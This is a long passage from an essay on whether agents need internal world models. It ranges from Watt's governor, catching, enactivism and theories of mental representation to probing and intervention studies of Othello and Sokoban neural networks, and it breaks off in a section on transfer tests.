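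In 1995 van Gelder contrasted this device with an imaginary computational governor that would do the same job in steps. It measures the flywheel's speed and compares it with the desired speed. If they differ, it measures the steam pressure, calculates the change in pressure needed and then how far to move the valve, and moves it. Then it starts again. Each step passes the next a number that stands for something in the engine.

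Van Gelder argued that representation, computation, step-by-step operation and division into message-passing parts usually go together, and that a steam engine's centrifugal governor has none of them. Engine speed and the angle of the governor's arms continuously affect each other, without messages passing between parts. He used the governor as an example of how a brain, a body and their surroundings might work together, without claiming that the governor thinks.

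In *The dynamical hypothesis in cognitive science*, van Gelder (1998) summarised the view as the claim that cognitive agents are dynamical systems, and defended it as an open empirical hypothesis. In the usual mathematical sense, a dynamical system is anything whose state changes over time by a fixed rule, which includes digital computers. Van Gelder therefore used the term more narrowly, for systems whose behaviour depends on quantities and on the distances between their states.

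### Does the arm angle stand for the engine's speed?

Bechtel, in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998), replies that the governor does contain a representation. On his account, one thing represents another if some further part of the system uses it as a stand-in. The angle of the arms carries information about the flywheel's speed, and the valve mechanism uses that information. The flywheel's speed cannot by itself open or close a valve, so Watt added the spindle and arms to convert it into a form that the valve could use.

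Van Gelder had anticipated an answer like this, pointing out that standard explanations of the governor never mention representation. Bechtel responds that these explanations still describe the arms as rising with the engine's speed and closing the valve, which is all the arms must do to stand in for the speed. He says people leave out the word "representation" because the device is so simple.

Van Gelder also argued that the governor's arms do not correlate properly with the engine's speed, because they lag behind it except when the engine is steady. But a representation can be late or wrong. If the belt that drives the spindle breaks, the arms drop as if the engine had stopped, the valve opens fully, and the engine races. A natural explanation is that the arms now misrepresent the speed.

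His main objection was that speed and angle continuously determine each other, a relationship too subtle to describe as one thing standing for another. Bechtel sees no conflict, because a stand-in can influence the thing it stands for. This seems right, since a driver's reading of the speedometer affects how fast the car goes but is still a reading of the car's speed.

Bechtel's definition is easy to satisfy, however. The bent strip in a thermostat and the float that shuts off the water in a cistern both meet it. He accepts that the governor is not particularly interesting and that its representation is "very low-level". The arm angle records only the present speed and is lost when the governor is disconnected from the engine, whereas an ant keeps its home vector when an experimenter picks it up. Nothing in the governor predicts what a change in the valve will do. Even if Bechtel is right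 that the arm angle is a representation, the governor regulates the engine without a world model.

Dynamical explanations can also include representations. Bechtel quotes a passage in which van Gelder and Robert Port allow that a dynamical system's states and parameter settings may represent things, and that the system can store knowledge. In their view, a dynamical system differs from a computer because its rules of change apply to numerical quantities, whatever those quantities represent.

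### The governor as a predictor

The governor also satisfies equations from a theory that many people associate with internal models. In active inference, an agent predicts what it will sense and reduces the error either by revising its estimate or by acting to make the prediction come true. Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg wrote down a model that the governor might have of the engine. In this model, the arm angle is a noisy reading of a hidden quantity *x*, and *x* returns to a set value *ψ*₀ at a rate *α*:

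*ψ* = *x* + noise

*x′* = −*α*(*x* − *ψ*₀) + noise

They then assumed that *α* is very large. The governor's best estimate of *x* in that case goes to *ψ*₀ almost immediately and stays there, whatever the arms do. The remaining way to reduce the error is to act, and the rule for action becomes

*a′* = −sin *ψ*₀ (*k*/*I*)(*ψ* − *ψ*₀)

This has the same form as the equation for the engine's speed near its steady state. The governor behaves as if it expected its arms to hang at an angle of *ψ*₀ and adjusted the steam until they did.

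Baltieri and colleagues call it a category mistake to look for the model inside the governor, because the noise terms and the size of *α* are the observer's assumptions. They also chose some constants so that the two equations would match, and they note that an observer could equally treat the engine as the agent and the governor as the environment it controls. They therefore reject the conclusion a computationalist might draw from the match, that the governor was making inferences all along.

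The derivation supports their conclusion. The estimate that was supposed to track the hidden quantity becomes a constant and drops out of the final equation, so no part of the governor has to encode it. The derivation also shows that even a very simple system can be described in terms of prediction, which makes such a description weak evidence about how brains work too.

### An agent evolved to catch circles

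The governor does nothing that looks like thinking, so a critic could accept everything van Gelder said about it and still doubt that it applies to minds. In *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (2003), Randall Beer studied a simulated agent with a slightly harder task, which was to catch falling circles and avoid falling diamonds.

The agent is a disc 30 units wide that can move only left and right. It has seven distance sensors spread over an angle of 30 degrees. The sensors feed seven sensory neurons, which connect to five neurons that influence one another. Those five drive two motor neurons that push the agent in opposite directions. Objects about as wide as the agent fall from starting points up to 50 units to its left or right.

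Beer left the strengths of the connections and the neurons' other settings to a program, which varied them at random and kept the better versions. An agent scored well if it finished close to circles and far from diamonds in 24 trials. Seven of 14 runs of this artificial evolution produced agents that scored above 90%. The best agent scored 99.83% on those trials and 97.08% on 10,000 new ones with random starting positions.

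This agent first moves until the object is in the middle of its view, then sweeps back and forth beneath it. If the object is a circle, the sweeps get smaller and the agent ends up underneath. If it is a diamond, the agent moves well away. The agent cannot avoid a diamond that starts exactly overhead, because its body and network are symmetrical and both motors therefore push equally hard.

The sweeps matter because each movement changes what the agent senses, and what it senses changes the next movement. Beer therefore analysed the agent and the falling object as one dynamical system before examining the agent's side of the interaction and then its neurons. In his view, the behaviour is a property of the whole system rather than of any one part. There might be no moment at which the network first classifies the object as a circle and then sends the result to the motors.

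In *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, Clark called the analysis a "tour de force" of dynamical modelling. He noted that the task seems, at least on the surface, to call for a more traditional explanation that breaks the problem into parts. The agent shows that evolution can produce the discrimination without anyone building in a description of either shape.

But it does not show that discrimination never involves internal states that stand for something. The object is in view for the whole trial, so the agent has little to remember. In 2007 Phattanasri, Chiel and Beer studied agents evolved for a task that does need memory. The agents had to learn which of two smells currently went with edible food, and the pairing could reverse without warning. The simplest successful agents had only three neurons. Their activity moved among a few distinct regions, depending on recent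 smells and meals, and the researchers concluded that the circuits worked by implementing finite-state machines. A finite-state machine moves between a fixed set of states according to its inputs, and is a standard object in the theory of computation.

In 2015 Beer and Paul Williams studied an agent that saw one falling object and then had to catch or avoid a second, depending on which was larger. They used information theory to trace how the neurons carried information about the first object's size until the second appeared, and dynamical analysis to explain how the agent's paths then diverged towards catching or avoiding the second object. They regarded the two descriptions as complementary. So the best-developed dynamical models of simple agents do not support a general ban on describing such agents in terms of information or computation.

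### How a fielder gets to the ball

Catching a high ball seems to require prediction. The ball takes several seconds to come down, and a baseball fielder starts to run long before a spectator can tell where it will land. One explanation is that the fielder estimates the ball's speed and direction, uses a model of how balls fly to work out the landing point, and runs there.

In 1968 the physicist Seville Chapman noticed that a fielder could do without the model. Suppose a ball leaves the bat towards the fielder at 20 metres per second horizontally and 20 vertically. If we ignore air resistance and round gravity to 10 metres per second squared, the ball lands after 4 seconds, 80 metres away. The fielder watches the angle at which he looks up at the ball. The tangent of this angle is the ball's height above his eyes divided by its horizontal distance from him. For fielders who stand still, and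 whose eyes we can treat as level with the ground, it changes as follows:

| Fielder's distance from the bat | After 1 s | After 2 s | After 3 s | Rise of the tangent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 m (too close) | 0.30 | 0.67 | 1.50 | Speeds up |
| 80 m (landing place) | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | Steady |
| 90 m (too far back) | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.50 | Slows down |

The steady rise in the middle row follows from the equations of the ball's flight. If *T* is the total flight time and *u* the horizontal speed, the ball's height at time *t* is ½*gt*(*T* − *t*), and its distance from the landing place is *u*(*T* − *t*). Dividing the height by the distance cancels the (*T* − *t*) and leaves *gt*/2*u*, which grows by the same amount every second.

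The fielder can therefore run back when the tangent's rise speeds up and run forward when it slows down. Researchers call this optical acceleration cancellation. If he keeps the tangent rising at a steady rate *c*, his distance from the ball is always its height divided by *ct*. When the height reaches zero, so does the distance, so he meets the ball without ever needing to know where it will land. The fielder who starts at 90 metres would run forward at a steady 2.5 metres per second and cover the 10 metres in exactly 4 seconds. This argument does not depend on the shape of the ball's path, so the rule also works with air resistance, provided he can run fast enough.

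A fielder who predicts the landing place and one who follows the cancelling rule will both catch most balls, often by similar routes. Philip Fink, Patrick Foo and William Warren (2009) separated the theories by having people catch balls in virtual reality and changing the ball's vertical motion in mid-flight. Suppose that the ball in the example reaches the top of its path, 20 metres up, then falls in a straight line at constant speed, landing at the usual place and time. If a fielder already standing at 80 metres had worked out the landing place from the first half of the flight, he would stay where he was. But the tangent would stop rising and stay at 0.50, so a fielder who followed the cancelling rule would start to run forward, away from the landing place.

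In the experiment, the catchers' movements matched the cancelling rule, not trajectory prediction or a rival rule of running so that the ball's image moves in a straight line. This is good evidence that people control their running by what they currently see, even in a task where prediction would help.

Other parts of catching do seem to involve prediction. In 2001, McIntyre, Zago, Berthoz and Lacquaniti studied astronauts catching a ball launched at them from above. In orbit, the ball moved at constant speed, but the astronauts tensed their arms too early, as if they expected gravity to speed it up. In 2005, Hayhoe and colleagues found that people catching a bouncing ball look ahead to where it will go after the bounce, and adjust within a few trials when the ball is replaced with a bouncier one. A fielder may get to the right place by cancelling the ball's optical acceleration and still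 need to predict its arrival to close the glove in time.

A planner could also have produced the cancelling rule. In 2016 Belousov and colleagues used a full model of the ball to calculate the best way for a catcher with noisy vision and delayed reactions to move. When the catcher had enough time to keep watching the ball, the best strategy looked like the known rules of thumb, including optical acceleration cancellation. With less time, the best strategy was predictive. This doesn't show that human fielders calculate this strategy, and the virtual-reality results suggest that they do not plan from a realistic model of flight. The rule encodes a useful fact about the geometry of flying balls, much as the right-hand rule encodes a fact about mazes. The fielder can benefit from the rule without representing that fact.

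### Purpose as self-maintenance

Enactivists would object that the governor and Herbert have no goals of their own. Watt wanted the engine to run steadily, and Brooks wanted the cans collected. The governor is not harmed if it fails to keep the engine steady.

Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch set out the enactivist view in *The Embodied Mind* (1991). They argued that an organism's own structure and activity determine which differences in its surroundings matter to it, and rejected the idea that the mind copies a world already divided into objects and properties. They illustrated their view with a simulated ring of cells, each on or off, that drifted in a random soup of ones and zeros, where contact with the soup could switch a cell. With one set of rules, the ring's pattern changed after an odd number of hits in a row at the same place, but not after an even number. An observer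 could call the ring a detector of odd sequences, although nobody had designed it to detect anything.

A living cell, unlike the ring, has to work to stay in existence. Its chemistry produces the membrane that holds the chemistry together. Humberto Maturana and Varela called this self-production "autopoiesis", and later enactivists based their account of purpose on it. Sugar, for example, is food only in relation to an organism that can use it to keep going.

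Ezequiel Di Paolo argued in 2005 that self-production alone does not explain how things can go better or worse for a cell that is still alive, because a cell either keeps producing itself or falls apart. He added a further condition, adaptivity. An adaptive system can detect whether it is heading towards the limit of what it can survive, and can act to turn away before it gets there.

A system can respond to a danger that has not yet arrived without forecasting it. A cell that reacts to a falling energy supply is responding to a present rate of change, much as *E. coli* does when it climbs a gradient.

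*E. coli* is a weaker example for enactivists than it first appears. Julius Adler showed in 1969 that the bacteria also swim towards some chemicals that they cannot use as food. Their receptors respond to the chemical itself, whatever its effect on the cell. This fits the idea that evolution has tuned a signal to stand for food, and that the signal can mislead. In 2010 Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo simulated a different kind of cell, whose metabolism controlled its tumbling. Such a cell approaches whatever currently feeds it and stops approaching a chemical that no longer does.

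That resembles the rats' reaction to devalued food, but the chemical's effects change only while the cell is taking it in. Adams and Dickinson's rats pressed the lever less even when pressing no longer brought any food. Self-maintenance may explain why food matters to a rat, but not how the rat connects the lever with a pellet that isn't there.

Recent work brings enactivism closer to its rivals. In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) suggest that an agent's goal determines how it describes the world. They object to the usual assumption in reinforcement learning that the agent describes the world first and then assigns values to what it has described. If you only want to reach the park, all routes there count as the same, but if you also want coffee on the way, you have to distinguish the routes that pass the café from those that do not.

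This agrees with the enactivist claim that an agent's concerns shape the world it deals with. But Amir and colleagues also assume that the agent uses a model of its environment to estimate how likely different experiences are. An agent can still need a model even when its goal determines which distinctions that model makes.

Virgo and colleagues' theorem lets an observer attribute models to a regulator. They suggest that these models may have more in common with enactivist meaning than with computationalist models, because they arise from the system's dynamics and are not meant to explain those dynamics.

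### Covariation and content

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin argue more directly against representation in simple minds. In *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013), they start from the fact that one thing can vary reliably with another without having any content about it. A state has content, in their sense, only if there is a condition under which it would be true or accurate. The number of rings in a tree trunk varies with the tree's age, but the rings do not represent the tree as eighty years old, and an extra ring from an unusual summer would not make them inaccurate.

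The scientific notion of information provides only covariation, so a brain cannot get content merely by picking up information. If basic minds have no content, they cannot think by computing over it. Hutto and Myin apply this to animals, infants and much of what adults do, such as reaching for a cup. They accept that people acquire thoughts with content by learning a language and taking part in shared practices of distinguishing true statements from false ones.

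The usual reply is that a state gets its content from its function. Bechtel agrees that covariation is not enough and adds that content also depends on how the information is used. Some cells in a frog's eye fire when a small dark shape moves across its view, and the frog snaps at the shape. Because the frog uses this activity to catch insects, the cells are bug detectors, and they are in error when they fire at a pellet waved by an experimenter. Bechtel also takes an example from the philosopher Ruth Millikan, in which an alarm designed to detect radiation leaks would represent leaks even if no leak ever occurred and every alarm were false, so covariation would not be necessary either.

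Hutto and Myin accept that evolution gives the frog's response a target, but deny that this gives the frog's state content, because selection cannot determine how the state represents that target. Where frogs evolved, nearly every small, dark, moving thing was both an insect and food. Snapping at it helped the frog however its state represented it, so nothing in the frog's history makes the state mean "insect" rather than "food" or "small dark thing". On their view, a frog that snaps at a pellet has failed to do what it evolved to do, as a heart does when it misses a beat, but has not believed anything false.

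The comparison with the heart works less well for the homing ant. Researchers can calculate where a displaced ant will search before they release it, by treating the vector as specifying a place and working out how far the ant is from the position the vector gives for it. They don't predict irregular heartbeats by treating the heart as mistaken about something. It may be unclear whether the ant's vector means "nest", "home" or "safe place", but the distance and direction it specifies are fairly clear.

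So the ant has a representation in the sense that it has a state that can be accurate or inaccurate. Hutto and Myin's argument shows that it may lack a more demanding kind of representation, one that describes its object under one definite concept. They would have to show that computation needs this stronger kind of content, and some definitions of computation do not mention content.

### Absent and abstract targets

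In 1994, Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio replied to Brooks, Beer and other critics of representation. They accepted that a robot can avoid chairs, or a simulated insect walk, without a model. But they thought the critics had chosen problems in which the relevant part of the world is always present and easy to detect. They called other problems "representation-hungry". Some of these involve something absent, imaginary or merely possible, as when a taxi driver considers a road he is not on. Others involve a property that takes too many physical forms for any simple sensor to detect. For example, someone picking out all the valuable objects in a room might choose a painting, a stamp and a violin, which have no shape or colour in common that makes them valuable.

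Herbert and the fielder fit this diagnosis because both rely on a signal that stays available until the task is done. An ant on a featureless salt pan cannot steer by its nest the way a fielder steers by the ball, because it cannot see the nest.

Enactivists have two main answers. One is that people often mistake an ordinary problem for a representation-hungry one, as many did with catching. Bechtel considers this a useful warning and agrees that many tasks that seem to need higher-level representations may not need them. The other answer, from Jan Degenaar and Myin in 2014, is that a thing's absence does not settle whether behaviour towards it involves representation. Past encounters change an organism's body and brain, and these changes can guide its behaviour when the things it encountered are absent. Whether the changes count as representations depends, they argue, on whether simpler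 behaviour towards present things already involves representation. Someone who thinks it doesn't has no reason to accept representations just because the target is absent.

This second answer is right about content in Hutto and Myin's demanding sense. It is less helpful for deciding whether an agent has a model, because a trace of the past can be a simple habit or something the agent can combine with other information. The bumblebees that stored a new vector alongside an old one and the rats in the devaluation experiments both had more than a habit. Neither animal has a language, so Hutto and Myin cannot explain these abilities by shared human practices. An enactivist can still deny that the rat's knowledge counts as content, but has to explain how traces of two separate experiences combine to produce the right action the first time the rat gets the lever back.

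## Whether an encoded model is really part of the agent

When a rat stops pressing a lever for food that has made it ill, it seems to combine its knowledge that the lever delivers the food with its knowledge that the food made it ill. An enactivist can still ask whether "knowledge" refers to something in the rat or is only a useful way for an observer to describe the rat. The same question applies to the theorems on regulators and capable agents, since many of them show only that an observer can attribute a model to an agent or infer one from its behaviour. The dispute is about what further fact, if any, would make the model part of the agent.

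### Giving a thermostat beliefs

Virgo and colleagues make the observer's role explicit. Their theorem treats the agent and its environment as two machines that run in sync. At each step, the agent's state determines its action. The action and the environment's state then determine the environment's next state and what the agent senses. The agent's next state depends on its current state and what it senses.

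The observer chooses a "good set", which contains every combination of agent state and environment state that counts as success. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains at least one group of combinations that the system never leaves once inside. This group is called the regulating set.

Suppose a thermostat has two states, on and off. The room warms by one degree a minute when the thermostat is on and cools at the same rate when it is off. After each minute, the sensor reads "low" at 19 °C or below, "middle" at 20 °C and "high" at 21 °C or above. A low reading turns the thermostat on, a high reading turns it off, and a middle reading leaves it as it was. The observer wants the room to stay between 19 and 21 °C.

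| Thermostat | Room | Room a minute later | Reading | Thermostat a minute later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | 19 °C | 20 °C | Middle | On |
| On | 20 °C | 21 °C | High | Off |
| Off | 21 °C | 20 °C | Middle | Off |
| Off | 20 °C | 19 °C | Low | On |

Each row leads to another row, so these four combinations form a regulating set. The good set contains two more combinations, but both lead out of it, because a thermostat that is on at 21 °C heats the room to 22 °C, and one that is off at 19 °C lets the room cool to 18 °C.

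The observer now lists the temperatures that go with each state of the thermostat. In symbols, if *R* is the regulating set, the belief that goes with agent state *x* is

*ψ*(*x*) = all environment states *y* for which (*x*, *y*) is in *R*

The thermostat can be on when the room is at 19 or 20 °C, so the observer interprets a thermostat that is on as believing that the room is at one of those temperatures, and one that is off as believing that the room is at 20 or 21 °C.

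These beliefs change as a reasonable person's would. Someone who knew only that the room was at 19 or 20 °C, and then heated it for a minute, would expect 20 or 21 °C. If the reading was then high, she would conclude that the room was at 21 °C. The thermostat turns off after this reading and believes 20 or 21 °C, which includes the right answer. If the reading was in the middle, she would conclude that the room was at exactly 20 °C. The thermostat stays on and believes 19 or 20 °C, which is vaguer but still correct. Under the theorem, an agent may forget information in this way, but its beliefs must never exclude a possibility that correct reasoning would leave open.

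This works for every good regulator, because the system never leaves the regulating set. If the present temperature goes with the thermostat's present state, the next temperature must go with the thermostat's next state, so a belief that starts out true stays true. Because the regulating set lies inside the good set, the agent also always believes that its goal is satisfied. This differs from how people usually describe a thermostat, which is that it turns on because it "thinks" the room is too cold.

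### A doorstop with a model

The device's beliefs depend on what the observer counts as success. If another observer counts anything from 18 to 22 °C as success, the largest regulating set grows. "On" is then paired with every temperature from 18 to 21 °C, and "off" with every temperature from 19 to 22 °C. The beliefs have become vaguer without any change in the device, and neither observer is wrong about how it works.

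The model can also be trivial. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which has only one state. The theorem applies to it, so an observer can say it has a model of the door and always believes the door is open. The model could also include the hinges, the wind and passers-by, but the doorstop's belief never changes, so its state gives no information about any of this. Virgo and colleagues contrast the doorstop with a detective, who rules out suspects as evidence comes in and whose beliefs therefore depend on what has happened. Most systems that interest biologists lie between the two.

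Baltieri and colleagues define another kind of triviality in their work on the internal model principle. Suppose a room contains a clock that neither affects the temperature nor responds to it. A second clock that keeps the same time would meet their definition of a model of the room and the first clock together. This model is trivial because it matches only the first clock, which does not interact with the rest of the system, so it carries no information about the temperature.

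The thermostat's model is not trivial in either way, since someone who sees whether the thermostat is on learns something about the room. But the theorem barely restricts how an agent handles mistakes. Suppose someone opens a window while the thermostat is on, and the room drops to 15 °C, which makes the thermostat's belief false. After a minute of heating, it gets a low reading that its belief had ruled out, and the theorem does not restrict what an agent may believe after such an "impossible" reading. The thermostat keeps believing that the room is at 19 or 20 °C until the room has warmed up enough to make this true.

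### The intentional stance

Virgo and colleagues build on attempts to formalise the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance. Dennett distinguished three ways to predict what a system will do. We can use the laws of physics, assume that it will work as its designer intended, or take the intentional stance. In the last case, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and expect it to act accordingly. Few people could predict a chess computer's next move from its circuits, but a good player often can by assuming that it wants to win and has noticed the threat to its queen.

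In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Dennett held that any system whose behaviour we can reliably predict by attributing beliefs and desires to it has beliefs, and that there is no deeper fact to discover. He did not think that this made beliefs imaginary, and argued in *Real Patterns* (1991) that the patterns that make the predictions work exist whether or not anyone notices them. For example, an observer cannot decide that a thermostat's "on" state means 21 °C and its "off" state means 19 °C. A thermostat that is on at 21 °C heats the room to 22 °C and then turns off, so under this interpretation it would believe that the room was at 19 °C when it was at 22 °C.

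Dennett also discussed a thermostat. The same control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so nothing inside it makes its states concern temperature in particular. If we give it more sensors and more ways to act, fewer environments will suit it, and we can interpret its states in fewer ways. On this view, a taxi driver's beliefs about London differ only in degree from a thermostat's beliefs about a room.

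But the intentional stance cannot distinguish between the two players of noughts and crosses, one of whom searches through possible continuations while the other looks up every move in a table. We can predict both equally well by assuming that they know the rules and want to win. Also, if having a model just means that an observer can predict the agent by attributing one to it, we cannot cite the model as the cause of the agent's success.

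### The work a representation has to do

Other philosophers want the model to be something inside the agent that affects what it does. In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), William Ramsey argued that anyone who calls an inner state a representation should explain how it functions as one, which he called the job description challenge. Showing that something outside causes the state and that the state causes behaviour is not enough. For example, the firing pin of a gun moves when someone pulls the trigger, and this movement fires the gun. The pin carries information about the trigger, but we can explain how a gun works without calling the pin a representation. Ramsey thought many of the "detectors" neuroscientists describe are relays of this kind.

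He was more favourable to inner states that work like maps. For example, two toy cars might have to get through an S-shaped track. One has rods at the sides that touch the walls and turn the wheels. The other has a pin that runs along a groove in a card, and it steers correctly *because* the groove has the same shape as the track. If someone put in the card for a different track, the second car would crash, and the mismatch would explain why, whereas the first car has no part that could be mismatched in this way.

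Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) gives a broader account, in which representations can work by correlation as well as by shared structure. The agent must use the correlation or shared structure to perform a task. Shea defines a task as an outcome that the agent achieves across varied conditions and that has been stabilised by natural selection, learning or its role in the organism's survival. A state represents whatever it must correspond to for us to explain the agent's success. For example, certain cells in a rat's hippocampus fire when the rat is in particular places, and cells for neighbouring places tend to activate one another. This pattern represents the layout of a maze only if the rat uses it, perhaps by running through a route in its head before choosing.

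On Shea's account, the agent's history determines its goal, rather than the observer. The desert ant's home vector clearly counts as a representation by his standard, because it changes with the ant's position, it guides the ant home, and selection explains why the ant has it. Ramsey's challenge is harder to meet, but the vector has more uses than a gun's firing pin, since the ant can also reverse the vector to return to a feeder.

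Frances Egan takes a middle position. In *How to Think about Mental Content* (2014), she argues that the essential part of a computational theory is the mathematical function that a mechanism computes. Her main example is David Marr's theory of vision, in which cells early in the visual system compute a function that picks out sharp changes in light intensity. In our world, these changes often mark the edges of objects, so scientists say that the cells represent edges. If light behaved differently, the same cells would compute the same function but would not help anyone find edges. Egan calls the talk of edges an explanatory "gloss", which connects the mathematics to what we wanted to explain, namely how people see objects.

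On this view, the circuit in the ant's brain really adds vectors, whatever the vectors represent. "The nest is 50 metres to the south-west" is a gloss that explains how the sum gets the ant home. The view depends on there being a fact about which function a mechanism computes, which some philosophers deny. But it usefully separates two questions: whether an agent contains a structure that changes with its surroundings and controls its behaviour, and what, if anything, that structure means. Experiments can answer the first but may not be able to settle the second.

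### Reading a board out of a network

Trained neural networks suit such experiments because researchers can read and alter everything inside them. A network passes numbers through a series of layers, and the numbers at each layer are its activations. Researchers can test whether they can read the state of the environment from the activations (decoding), whether changing the activations changes behaviour to match (intervention), or whether what the network has learned helps it with new tasks (transfer).

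The best-known example uses Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap some of the opponent's discs in a line, and those discs then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small language model on 20 million games of random legal moves (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022). The network was given only the list of squares played in each game, not the board or the rules. After training, its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. It had not simply memorised the games, because a network trained only on games that excluded one of the four possible opening moves still made illegal predictions just 0.02% of the time on games outside its training data.

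The researchers then trained a second, much smaller network, called a probe, to read the contents of each square from the first network's activations. At the best layer, the probe got 1.7% of the squares wrong, or about one square per board. The same kind of probe got about 26% wrong on an untrained network, so most of the information came from what the first network had learned. A linear probe, which can only add up weighted activations, got more than 20% wrong. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that this was because the network records discs as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, a form that a linear probe can read, rather than as black or white.

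*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains the result with an analogy. Suppose something outside your window has only ever heard the moves of your Othello games, and it starts calling out legal moves itself. You look outside and find two kinds of seeds arranged in a grid that exactly matches the position in your game. You would conclude that the caller was keeping track of the board.

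But decoding can also succeed because of the probe's own abilities. *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (2026) describes a decoder that tracked events in short, simple stories with 98.1% accuracy from a language model's activations. It did just as well (98.5%) with only the model's initial encodings of the words in each sentence, before the model had combined them, so the decoder could evidently track the story by itself.

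In other cases, the information is already present in how people use words. Researchers have decoded the locations of cities and the lifetimes of historical figures from large language models. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) shows that much of the same information can be decoded from older word encodings, which give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that appear near it in texts. A model that places Lyon near Marseille may have learned mainly that people mention them in similar contexts.

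A network can also contain information that it doesn't use. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studies networks trained on nested brackets. Probes could decode how deeply the brackets were nested, how far apart two brackets were in the nested structure, and which open bracket came last. Removing the depth and distance information from the activations had almost no effect on performance, but performance collapsed when the researchers stopped the network from attending to the last open bracket. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result in a larger language model, Qwen3 14B. Probes could often decode which category a concept belonged to, but altering that information only weakly affected the words the model predicted.

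### Moving the discs

Li and colleagues also tested whether the Othello network uses its record of the board. They altered the activations until the probe's output changed for one disc, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. They did this for 1,000 positions that can arise in play and 1,000 that cannot. The predictions contained on average 0.12 errors per position in the first group and 0.06 in the second, compared with about 2.6 if the predictions had not changed.

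The impossible positions are the more impressive result, because the network could not have learned responses to them in training. In one example, the researchers changed a disc's colour at one layer, and the next layer restored the true colour, presumably by working it out again from the list of moves. They had to repeat the change at several layers before it lasted.

A state can pass an intervention test without being much of a model. If someone switches the thermostat off when the room is at 19 °C, it stops heating, just as it would if the room were at 20 or 21 °C. So its state passes the test, though it may be only one of Ramsey's relays. In the Othello network's record, by contrast, the effect of changing one disc depends on all the others. The same change can make one move legal in one position and a different move illegal in another. This is good evidence that the network uses the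 discs together, as a board.

Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, extended the experiment to networks trained on two versions of the game at once, including a variant in which trapped discs disappear from the board. They trained a probe on positions from one version and used it to alter the network's record of the board in the other. This worked nearly as well as using a probe trained on that second version. They also trained a network on ordinary Othello together with a version that had scrambled names for the squares. This network learned the same board twice, in two orientations. Its records for the two versions had a similarity of only about 0.03 on a scale up to 1, but a single rotation raised this to 0.98, whereas unrelated records would have reached only 0.68.

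Chawla and colleagues use "world model" to mean only a record of the present state. An Othello network must have learned which discs each move flips in order to update its record of the board. But none of these experiments shows it comparing possible moves by their consequences, and its training only required it to continue a list of moves.

### Plans in a model-free agent

A network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban comes closer to using a predictive model. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small maze. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that learned the game from 250 million moves. No part of the agent was designed to predict the results of its actions.

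The researchers trained simple probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if it ever did, and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Probes given the agent's activations predicted both far better than probes given only the maze. The predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In some mazes, the agent seemed to start with an obvious route that would not work and then replace it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the routes decoded from its activations became more accurate during the wait.

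They then tried to change the plans. They built 200 mazes with a short and a long route for the agent to walk, and 200 with a short and a long route for it to push a box along. Normally, the agent took the short route. The researchers altered its activations to mark the short route as one it would not use and the start of the long route as one it would. As a control, they made changes of similar size in random directions. The table gives the percentage of mazes that the agent then solved by the long route.

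| Layer altered | Walking route, real change | Walking route, random change | Box route, real change | Box route, random change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

Random changes also often sent the agent the long way, so part of the effect may come from simply disturbing it. But the real changes worked much better, and they altered the agent's behaviour over many moves.

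These probes detect a plan, not a model of what actions do. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found part of such a model in a similar Sokoban network, where some connections encode how each action changes a box's position. The network uses these connections to extend routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and it can remove the last few steps of a route that leads nowhere and try another. So model-free training produced an agent that uses part of a transition function to choose its actions. This is the best evidence from any trained network for the claim about use, although it comes from one kind of puzzle. Bush and colleagues leave open whether agents in general would learn to plan this way.

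### Could intervention tests be circular?

Richens and colleagues warn that experimenters who rely on interventions may be assuming what they want to prove. An intervention succeeds if the agent acts sensibly for the altered state. Expecting this means assuming that the agent would still do well when its circumstances change. Richens and Everitt proved earlier that an agent that does well under enough such changes must have a causal model, so anyone who takes the sensible response for granted has already assumed the model.

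The warning matters less for an experiment that could have failed. Nothing guaranteed that the Othello network would predict the right moves for an impossible board, and altering the category information in Qwen3 14B had little effect. The warning is more serious when an alteration has no effect. The network may lack a model, or the experimenter may have altered only one of several copies of it. To rule out the second explanation, we would already have to know how the network would behave if the alteration had worked.

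Richens and colleagues add that when experimenters train a probe on the correct answers, it can be unclear whether the model is in the agent, the probe or the two together. Comparisons with untrained networks and raw input reduce this problem but don't remove it. Richens and colleagues' own method needs no probe, but it cannot show that the agent uses the model.

### Orbits without gravity

Transfer tests check for a world model without a probe, by giving a network new tasks in the same environment. If the network has learned how that environment works, the knowledge should help it with those tasks. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*. They trained a network on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an *R*² above 0.9999, where 1 would mean no error.

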